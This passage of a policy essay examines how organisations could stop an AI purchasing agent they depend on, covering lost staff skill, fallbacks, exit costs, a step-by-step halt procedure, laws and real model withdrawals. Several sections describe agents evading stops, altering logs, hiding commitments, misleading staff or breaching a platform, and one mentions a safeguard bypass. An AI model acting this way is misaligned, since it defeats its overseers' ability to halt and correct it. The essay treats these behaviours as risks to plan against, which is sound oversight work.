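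*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that competition pushes companies to rely on AI because those that refuse fall behind. As AI speeds up the competition, keeping up takes still more AI. People lose the skills they would need to take back control, and "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed people's work and support, and that this reason weakens as AI replaces people. Both arguments apply even if the AI doesn't resist shutdown.

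These claims are argued rather than measured, and they are strongest when nobody keeps an alternative to the AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree that an organisation can keep legal authority over an AI and physical access to it, yet find it hard to intervene because nothing else can do the AI's work. They don't think this is inevitable, since independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transitions all make stopping easier.

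But one company's fallback may depend on what other companies do. If only the grocery chain stops its agent, it can hire buyers from its rivals. If twenty chains use the same faulty model and all stop it in the same week, they will compete for the same few buyers. If every chain let its buyers go years ago, there will be nobody to hire. Each chain's plan could seem sound and still fail in the case Christiano worried about.

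### How much skill people lose

The most discussed evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

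*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients differed between the two periods, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and two other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The first objection is only partly right, because the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. One of the two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, is weak evidence against the finding. It fell by about a fifth, in line with the main result, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The other measure is stronger evidence against it, because doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that a simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out seasonal changes or other trends.

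A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The figures are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
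|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. The trial could have missed a modest loss, since it left out small polyps and some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results also differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors who had trained with the software did better afterwards, though the study included only six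 doctors.

All these doctors still performed the whole procedure, with software that only pointed things out on the screen, whereas the chain's buyers have stopped buying. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, describes a closer case, a company that discontinued its automated accounting system. The accountants had lost skills, but this had no visible effect until the system stopped. The loss then disrupted their daily work and the company's processes. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) adds that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss. These case studies don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that asking staff whether they could still do the job is a poor test.

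How people use AI seems to affect how much skill they keep. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let some of them use an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled of two trials, with 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last problems and the others solved 77%. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But those who asked for hints may have differed in other ways, and the sessions lasted only about fifteen minutes. Nobody lost pay for a wrong answer, so the gap may partly reflect effort. If something similar holds for buyers, an agent that asks them to choose between two suppliers will preserve more of their skill than one that asks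 them to approve a finished order.

### Keeping enough skill in reserve

A promise to retrain staff after a halt leaves a gap until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, work out how large a reserve would cover it. Suppose a company needs a level of skill *K*\*, keeps a share *q* of its skill from one period to the next, and has to wait *L* periods after the halt before new training helps. It must start with at least

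*K*\* / *q*<sup>*L* − 1</sup>.

Suppose the grocery chain needs the equivalent of 10 practised buyers, loses 10% of its remaining skill each month, and takes four months to train anyone. If it starts with 10, it will have 9 in the second month, 8.1 in the third and 7.3 in the fourth. To have at least 10 throughout, it must start with 13.7. The real figure would probably be lower, since people who buy food by hand every day after a halt would stop losing the skill.

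Gan and Gan also simulate organisations whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. The organisations differ only in how good their checker is, and each decides how much to spend on practice and training.

| Errors caught | While the checker works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakest checker** | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
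| **Middling checker** | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| **Best checker** | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker has the least skilled staff, because its people add little while the checker works. The organisation foresees that its staff will lose skill and bears the full consequences of every error, so the loss isn't due to carelessness. Over the long run it also misses fewer errors than the others. But if someone halts a very good system after a long run without trouble, the staff will be at their least skilled.

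An organisation could instead set a minimum, such as always being able to catch half of all errors without the checker. In the simulation, this adds nothing to the costs of the first two organisations, which already meet the standard, and about 15% to the costs of the third. With a minimum, the organisation also does not have to estimate how often the checker will fail, which it may not be able to learn from its own history.

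Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. The chain could similarly have its remaining buyers order for one store by hand.

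It would also have to check that the practice works. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in real cases and testing people without their usual tools. The director could give the buyers a hundred sound orders and a hundred faulty ones, then count both the faulty orders they approve and the sound ones they reject, because a buyer who rejected every order would catch every fault.

Counting staff is a poor substitute for such a test, because a chain may have plenty of people who can place an order but nobody who can settle a dispute with a dairy. The AI conference ICLR developed a similar imbalance between 2024 and 2025. Its number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32%, and each chair's load rose from about 12 papers to 14.

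A longer exercise would expose problems that no one thought to test. In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers went without language models for four days, which revealed gaps in how they worked. If one store ran without the agent for a week, the chain might discover the closed telephone desks before it needed them.

### What a fallback costs and who pays

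The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars. According to the ledger of exit costs, the chain would lose 950 if it stopped the agent after fourteen months. A fallback can't reduce the 380 of this that comes from contract fees and unsaleable goods, but it can reduce the rest.

| Part of the exit cost | Without a fallback | With one | What the chain pays for | Price per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
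| **Rebuilding the stock record** | 230 | 30 | A nightly copy that the staff can read | 3 |
| **Hiring and training buyers** | 240 | 50 | Two former buyers who order by hand one week in ten | 12 |
| **Taking over queries and invoices** | 100 | 20 | An outside firm on standby | 5 |
| **Total** | **570** | **100** | | **20** |

The fallback lowers the exit cost from 950 to 480, and the stopping threshold from 95% to about 50%. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the agent is faulty and somebody finds out in time. The fallback then saves an average of 5% of 470, or 23.5, and costs 20, so it is only just worth having.

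That calculation counts everyone's losses. A chain that bears only 300 of the loss from a hygiene fault would keep a faulty agent at either exit cost, so it has no reason to pay for a fallback it would never use. In Gan and Gan's simulation with the middling checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm from its errors keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. When the checker first fails, the first organisation catches 23% of errors, while the second catches 50%.

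Companies may also neglect fallbacks for less calculated reasons. University of Queensland's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes how efficiency gains at the company in the accounting case overshadowed abstract worries about expertise until something went wrong. Afterwards, the accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and blamed complacency. He may well have been right about both, but a manager with quarterly or annual targets will see the cost of a fallback in every report and its benefit only if the agent has to stop.

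Competition makes this worse. A chain that spends 20 a year on a fallback has to charge slightly more than a rival that doesn't. A rule that applies to both removes that disadvantage.

### Rules that already require a way out

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, already imposes such a rule on financial firms. They must have exit strategies for any outside computer service that supports a critical or important function. This means identifying alternatives, planning how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house, and testing the plan sufficiently. They must be able to leave a provider without disrupting their business or harming the service their clients receive. A bank that bought an agent from an outside company for such a function would have to meet this standard, but a grocery chain would not.

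The EU's Data Act covers customers of cloud services in general and has applied since 12 September 2025. Under the text adopted in 2023, a provider cannot demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if that is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching. These rules would help the chain move its stock record to another provider, if the agent's vendor counts as a cloud provider. However, the vendor may hold back its own trade secrets, which might be partly inseparable from what the agent has learned about late dairies, and the chain would still be without its buyers.

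People's competence gets less attention in law. The EU's AI Act requires those who deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. As Gan and Gan note, the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

The closest equivalent to a plan for stopping an indispensable agent is the *resolution plan*, which large banks have had to prepare since the 2008 financial crisis to show how they could fail without bringing down the economy. US regulators can reject a plan that isn't credible and, if the bank doesn't fix it, impose tighter capital requirements or limit the bank's growth. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase. A similar rule for agents might stop a company from giving its agent more work until the company had shown it could manage without the agent.

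A plan can satisfy regulators and still go unused. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready. They instead arranged a takeover by a rival bank, UBS, because they feared that using the plan would set off a wider financial crisis.

### Work that nobody else can do

Well-practised staff can be a useful fallback even for an agent whose work no person can match, because they only have to keep things acceptable for long enough. The six buyers could place 600 of the 3,000 daily orders, which might be enough if the shops sold a fifth of their usual range for a month. The chain would lose sales and have to rent some storage, but people could still buy food.

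Similarly, Gan and Gan find that an organisation can make up for lost skill by flagging more work as suspect. After losing its checker, the organisation that had the best one catches 21.5% of errors if it wrongly flags 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if it wrongly flags 20%. In other cases, an organisation may be able to delay a decision or suspend the service, and might then need few or no people in reserve.

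Another AI could take over if people can't. If an AI that people depended on shut itself down, Conitzer thinks they could perhaps go back to an earlier, slightly less capable model, provided the damage from the shutdown wasn't too immediate. But if the AI learned how to shut itself down from a widely publicised discovery, earlier models might be able to do the same. He suggests designing the ways an AI can shut itself down so that it either finds them right away or never does, which would leave people less time to become dependent.

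A standby purchasing agent has a more ordinary version of the same weakness. It may come from a different company but run on the same model as the first agent, or it may learn from the first agent's orders to favor cheap, dirty suppliers. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a fallback must be independent of the failure it is meant to cover. With two independent agents, the director could stop either one, but not both. That is enough if one product is bad, but it doesn't help if the reason for stopping is doubt about AI agents in general.

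For some work, neither people nor another system may be able to provide even a reduced service. The overseer then has to decide before deployment whether the benefits justify running an agent whose shutdown would do unacceptable harm. A cautious company could give the agent more work only when a tested fallback can cover it, and give up some profit. Armies may not have that choice. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a force without AI would be outmatched, so removing it would endanger the country's security, and no regulator can make rival armies keep the same reserves.

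## Carrying out the stop

A fallback is useful only if somebody can move the work over to it when the agent is halted, while contracts and deliveries are still in progress. Older industries have long dealt with machines that are dangerous to leave on and awkward to turn off. Perez draws on their practice to distinguish four kinds of stop: simple, sequenced, networked and distributed.

### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

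An escalator needs only a simple stop because the danger is visible, anyone may press the red button, and stopping usually makes riders safer. Even so, escalators have both a "glide stop" for routine halts, which brings the steps gently to rest, and a red button that stops them abruptly. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its buttons until an escalator had strangled a rider, because it worried about pranksters. In Boston, a man died after an escalator trapped him in February 2026, and the transit authority then urged riders to use the button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

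A chemical plant has to be shut down in sequence. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reacting material under control, so cutting the power can cause a dangerous release. Trained staff follow a written sequence of steps to shut the plant down, and engineers often design its safety system so that a power failure moves the process towards a safe state. An industrial standard for machinery distinguishes a category 0 stop, which removes the power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power.

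On a railway, stopping one train endangers the next, so the stop has to be coordinated with other trains. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations, the driver chooses where to stop, because a tunnel is a bad place to let people out.

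A halt can also remove whatever was keeping things safe. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Hand brakes and air brakes together kept it from rolling, and the air brakes needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Stopping a purchasing agent could remove a safeguard in the same way. If the agent sends a message every Friday to hold back the next week's melons, stopping it would let the next shipment go ahead.

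Stopping an AI agent requires what Perez calls a distributed stop, which can involve all of these difficulties at once. An agent's parts run on different companies' machines, so stopping one part may leave the rest running. A capable agent may also act to get around the stop.

### The steps, in order

Suppose the director decides on a Monday evening to stop the purchasing agent, which has a fault but shows no sign of hostility. A sensible order would be:

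1. **Check that the order is genuine.** Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. California's rules for oil refineries offer a good model of who may do what: any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.
2. **Bar new commitments.** The director tells the bank to refuse new payments from the agent and the signing service to reject its signature. This takes minutes and keeps the exit cost from growing while the staff do everything else.
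3. **Copy the records.** The staff will need the logs to find out what the agent has promised, and Perez warns that cutting the power can corrupt or destroy them.
4. **Withdraw the agent's credentials.** The staff should change the passwords but keep the accounts open, so that they can still cancel orders from them.
5. **Find whatever is still running.** This includes both sub-agents, any tasks scheduled for later and any copies of the agent. The staff should compare the agent's own list with the bank's pending payments and the suppliers' order books.
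6. **Hand over what must continue.** Milk, bread and the morning deliveries each need a named person or a standby firm.
7. **Cancel the rest or compensate for it,** using the record of how to undo each action.
8. **Decide whether the agent may run again,** and on what evidence.

In the seventh step, deadlines matter more than the size of each commitment. Suppose redirecting Tuesday's trucks would save 15 (in thousands of dollars, as before) if done by 4 a.m., cancelling a batch of cheese would save 20 if done before noon, and giving notice on the milk contract would save 60 at any time this month. A buyer who starts with the milk contract because it is the largest, and spends Tuesday morning on it, will miss the other two deadlines and lose 35.

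The fourth and fifth steps are harder than they look, because no single switch reaches the whole agent. Perez lists six places where somebody can intervene:

| Where to intervene | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model** | Instructions it has already issued | The model's provider |
| **Connections to tools and services** | The program may retry or find another tool | The grocery chain |
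| **The server that runs the program** | The program, if it starts again elsewhere | The chain or a cloud company |
| **The servers that run the model** | The program, with tool calls already under way | The model's provider |
| **The processors** | Work on other hardware | The chip maker or a regulator |
| **The electricity supply** | Everything the agent has set going outside | A utility or data centre |

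Stopping all six would still leave the orders, payments and messages that the agent has already sent. The director can prepare for these by changing beforehand what happens when nobody gives an instruction. The old railway treated silence as a sign of danger, and the plant moves towards a safe state when the power fails. The chain could similarly agree with its suppliers that melon orders lapse after a week without confirmation, and that milk and bread revert to a fixed basic delivery. The shops would then move towards an acceptable state when the agent stopped. Somebody has to choose the default for each product, because the shelves would be empty if every order lapsed.

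### Stopping and tidying up at the same time

A *wind-down* is the ordered closing, transfer or offsetting of an agent's commitments around a halt. The agent is often the best qualified to carry it out, since it has details such as which dairy will accept a late cancellation and which truck is half empty. But it can do this work only while it is running, so it cannot be halted until its part of the work is done.

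Aviation regulators accept a short delay even in an emergency. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". Letting them fly for a few more hours posed little danger compared with diverting them. An agent's wind-down, however, can last weeks, and the overseer may have ordered the stop because the agent's judgment was no longer reliable.

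The director has four main options:

- *Stop at once.* The staff withdraw the agent's credentials on Monday night and deal with whatever turns up.
- *Hand over gradually.* The agent keeps working while staff take over one part of the business at a time.
- *Let the agent wind itself down with restricted permissions.* It may propose cancellations and answer questions, but it may not sign, pay, start sub-agents or extend its own deadline.
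- *Carry out a prepared plan.* The staff stop the agent at once and follow instructions that they wrote and rehearsed months earlier.

The best choice depends on the chance that the agent means harm. With invented costs in thousands of dollars, the options might compare like this:

| | Agent is merely faulty | Agent means harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop at once, without a plan** | 500 | 500 |
| **Hand over gradually** | 250 | 1,000 |
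| **Restricted wind-down by the agent** | 300 | 600 |
| **Stop at once and carry out a prepared plan** | 330 | 330 |

A gradual handover causes the smallest losses when the agent means well, because good contracts continue without interruption. It causes the largest when the agent is hostile, because the agent keeps its normal powers over everything staff have not yet taken over. Restricting its permissions reduces the possible damage, but a hostile agent can still do harm by cancelling things, such as Thursday's milk delivery. A person should therefore approve its cancellations and limit how many it can make in a day.

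If *b* is the chance that the agent means harm, the expected cost is 250 + 750*b* for a handover and 300 + 300*b* for a restricted wind-down. Without a plan, the director should choose the handover when *b* is below about 11%, the restricted wind-down between 11% and 67%, and an immediate stop above that. With a plan, the director should still choose the handover below about 11%, but carry out the plan above that. On these figures, a restricted wind-down is worth considering only when nobody has prepared a plan.

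An agent under real suspicion should therefore stop at once, and people should do the unwinding. The second and fourth steps of the procedure should then happen at the same time, without warning, and staff should take the records from copies the agent could not edit. Signs that justify this include hidden contracts, altered logs and any interference with an earlier stop. Perez thinks the more common problem in realistic settings is an agent that drifts off course one sensible-looking step at a time, so most halts will probably involve faulty rather than hostile agents.

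A faulty agent can help replace itself, but only with tasks that its fault does not affect. If the purchasing agent favours suppliers that skip hygiene checks, it can safely pass on the delivery schedule, but it should not recommend replacement suppliers. Similarly, an agent that orders too much cheese may be bad at choosing which cheese orders to cancel.

The director can also take away all the agent's tools and keep the model only to answer questions. Its answers then have no effect unless a person acts on them. This keeps much of the agent's knowledge available, at little risk if the agent is honest. A dishonest agent could still cause harm by misleading the staff, for example by falsely telling them that a reliable dairy has cancelled. To check, they would have to phone the dairy, which they could have done without asking the agent.

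A prepared plan seems the best general answer, and it serves much the same purpose as Yudkowsky's abortable plans without requiring the agent to make them. But it goes out of date. A plan written in January won't include contracts the agent signed between then and September, and following it might cost nearly as much as stopping the agent without one. The agent could update the list of commitments every night, but a hostile agent could leave some out, so staff would need to check the list regularly against supplier and bank records.

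The plan also depends on outsiders. The bank has to block payments on a Monday night, the cloud company has to shut down a server, and the agent's vendor has to answer the telephone. Perez argues that the law should require an interruption plan before deployment and make it binding on every party needed to carry it out.

### What the rules require

Few rules cover how to stop an AI system, and fewer cover what happens afterward. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service or to make stopping possible. Only three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. None specifies the order of the steps for carrying out a stop.

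Under the EU's AI Act, human overseers of a high-risk system must have a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define "safe state". A company that uses such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Perez points out that the Act fixes the order in which the parties inform one another but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

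A grocery chain's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk. If it did, turning it off would not be enough to reach a safe state in any useful sense. A better test would be whether the agent can no longer place orders, every open commitment has a named owner, and the shops can get food the next morning.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. It would also have required them to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez credits the bill as the first proposal to recognise that a shutdown can itself cause harm. But the infrastructure clause could also have given developers an excuse to leave a model running. The more a power grid depended on the model, the stronger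 that excuse would have been, and the clause did not require anyone to reduce the dependence.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would require some AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

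The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after certain incidents outside testing. These include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, even if nobody is hurt. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. It could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

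When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider whether to require that companies be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring recoverability, but the Secretary could consider the requirement and leave it out. An agent that followed instructions but signed so many contracts that it became too costly to stop would not trigger the emergency power.

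The grocery chain would not be covered, but the developer of the model behind its agent might be. An order to that developer could halt the purchasing agent without notice, so the chain's plan should work even if nobody at the chain chose to stop the agent.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The bill might not have covered the incident just before it, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast noted that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

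The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, is not binding, but it gives more practical guidance than the laws do. It recommends that developers put the stop controls outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. It also recommends a series of steps short of termination: slowing the agent down, pausing it, isolating it, or redirecting it mid-task. The company that deploys the agent should decide how serious a problem must be to justify each step.

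The Consensus places the duty to revert an agent's effects on whoever controls the agent's environment. That may be the company that deploys the agent, the platform that hosts it, or both. The host can restore a damaged database from a backup, but it cannot cancel a milk contract to which it is not a party. The chain can cancel the contract but may have no access to the server where the next order is waiting. The two companies would need to agree before deployment on which of them reverts which effects.

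### Who pays for the broken contracts

The chain normally owes the cancellation fees, even if a fault in the agent caused the halt, because the agent signed in the chain's name and owns nothing to pay with. The chain may be able to recover the fees from the agent's vendor, depending on their contract. If a government order caused the halt, the chain would also have to check whether its supply contracts excuse it. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the Singapore Consensus principle provides compensation for suppliers or users.

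Some losses fall on people who have no contract to rely on. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, and the government issued another with the same effect. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, new permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Even with a contract, a farm that had expanded to supply the grocery chain might receive its full cancellation fee and still have to sell its new cows at a loss.

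Who bears these losses affects whether anyone orders the stop. A chain that pays for everything may hesitate to halt a dangerous agent, while suppliers that bear the losses will ask for better terms next time. The parties can settle this in advance with a clause that sets a fixed fee for ending the contract because of a fault in the agent. Suppose the milk contract has six months left and would cost the chain 60 to end, and the clause reduces that to 20. If the chain has a 5% chance of needing the clause, a saving of 40 makes it worth 2, so the chain could offer the dairy a slightly higher price for including it.

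### Deciding whether to restart

Once the agent is off and the shops are managing without it, someone will want to restart it. The aviation regulator lifted the ban on the 737 MAX in November 2020, after specifying corrective actions that each aircraft had to undergo before flying again. It had not set a date for the return. Perez finds no AI rule that settles who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. Anthropic's two models returned in stages in June and July 2026, after the company trained a filter to block the method of bypassing their safeguards that had worried the government, but no statute required this.

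Restarting an agent should require stronger evidence that it is sound than leaving it running does. In the earlier example, the agent would save 50 over the next year if sound and cost 1,000 if it had the hygiene fault. With an exit cost of 200, the director should have kept it running unless the chance of a fault was above 24%. After the halt, the chain has paid the exit cost and cannot recover it by restarting, so the director should restart the agent only if the chance of a fault is below 50/1,050, or about 5%. If an inspection cuts the estimate from 30% to 15%, the agent should stay off, even though a 15% estimate before the halt would have justified leaving it on.

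This assumes that the fallback works. If the shops are still losing money because the buyers can't cope, restarting the agent would end those losses. Let *R* be the further loss the chain expects if the agent stays off. The director should then restart the agent when the chance of a fault is below

(50 + *R*) / 1,050.

If *R* is 150, the limit rises from 5% to 19%, and the director should restart the agent even with a 15% chance of a fault. A chain with a poor fallback may therefore stop a suspect agent on Monday and have good reason to restart it by Friday, even if no one has repaired it.

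## Checking whether people would still stop the agent

In the invented figures for the grocery chain, a rising exit cost eventually keeps the director from stopping an agent that the chain should never have installed. This is harder to detect in practice, because people keep systems running for many reasons. They may think the system is harmless, prefer it to the alternatives, or lack the authority to stop it.

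One way to separate these reasons is to ask whether the overseer would switch to another arrangement if switching involved no expense, effort or disruption. An overseer who would still refuse is keeping the system for its benefits. If the overseer would switch under those conditions but won't in practice, the system stays because of the burdens of switching. Three recent withdrawals of AI models give some idea of how people would answer.

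### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Two days later, Amazon told US officials that it had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on 12 June trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model. The government then issued the order against foreign users that led Anthropic to cut off everyone.

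Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable a request about once a minute, and the first failure came at 9:59 p.m. The error message told him to use an older model, Opus 4.8. Among organisations defending computer systems, Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had an earlier version of Mythos, while others lost access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

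People who wanted the order reversed argued that stopping would do harm. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, and that many warned it would weaken American cyber defences. Anthropic objected to recalling "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but used most of its statement to dispute the danger. It said the vulnerabilities found were minor and that other public models could find them too.

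The critics mostly described losing a better model, which they would have felt even if switching had been effortless. Fable had been public for three days, so few people can have come to depend on it. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to switch away from a system, though it fits the expectation that a system is easiest to stop when it is new. The government also bore little of the loss from its own order.

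The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a source who put their number at more than 100. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, to users who had a lot to lose without it. They were also the users the government trusted most, which may better explain why they got access first.

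Officially, the danger had fallen. According to GovCon Wire, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that a new filter blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

Other motives make it hard to say how much the cost mattered. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that administration officials complained Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order on cybersecurity. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out that investors now had to consider whether the government might switch off the company's main product overnight. Amazon owned part of Anthropic but also sold rival models.

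### Claude at the Defense Department

The US Defense Department's attempt to stop using Anthropic's Claude models is better evidence, because Claude was already part of its systems. The dispute was about contract terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose.

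On 27 February 2026, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. PBS reported that he gave the Pentagon six months to phase out what was already embedded in military platforms. Of the three cases, this exception is the clearest sign of users being given longer to stop using an AI system because it was hard to remove. The government's dispute with Anthropic was the same across agencies, but it allowed more time where Claude was harder to remove.

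The deadline then moved. Six months from the announcement would have been 27 August, but a memo of 6 March set a limit of 180 days, or 2 September. A nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, which moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Bureaucracy may explain this delay better than any difficulty in replacing Claude.

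Replacing Claude at the Pentagon involved two difficulties that would not appear in a contract. It was hard to find where Claude was used, because software companies build on one another's products and a contractor may not know that an application relies on Anthropic. Staff also had to learn how the replacement goes wrong. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a researcher said that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

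According to Circlo, a minor news site, some of the reluctance to give up Claude came from defence IT staff who thought it was better than its competitors. They would presumably have refused to switch even if switching had cost nothing.

The department still made progress in replacing Anthropic's models. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that the department signed agreements on 1 May with seven other companies to put their AI on its classified networks. By mid-June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials in September expected to finish moving all classified work by October.

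*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that in August a judge struck down the wider blacklisting of Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude. In September an appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Until then, officials had some reason to go slowly, because a ruling against them might have forced them to undo any work they had done to remove Claude.

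The exit cost probably delayed this stop by months but did not prevent it. The Pentagon had a strong political motive, a huge budget and seven willing suppliers, which a grocery chain would not have. It also switched from one company's AI to another's, so nobody learned what it would cost to work without AI.

In the two Anthropic cases, the government gave its own military six months to exit in February, but gave Anthropic's customers only an evening in June. The alleged dangers differed and Fable was only three days old, which may partly explain the difference. But we would also expect it if overseers give more weight to the burden of exiting when it falls on them.

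### GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others were attached to its warm manner. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their work.

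OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice and despite protests from some of the people still using it. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

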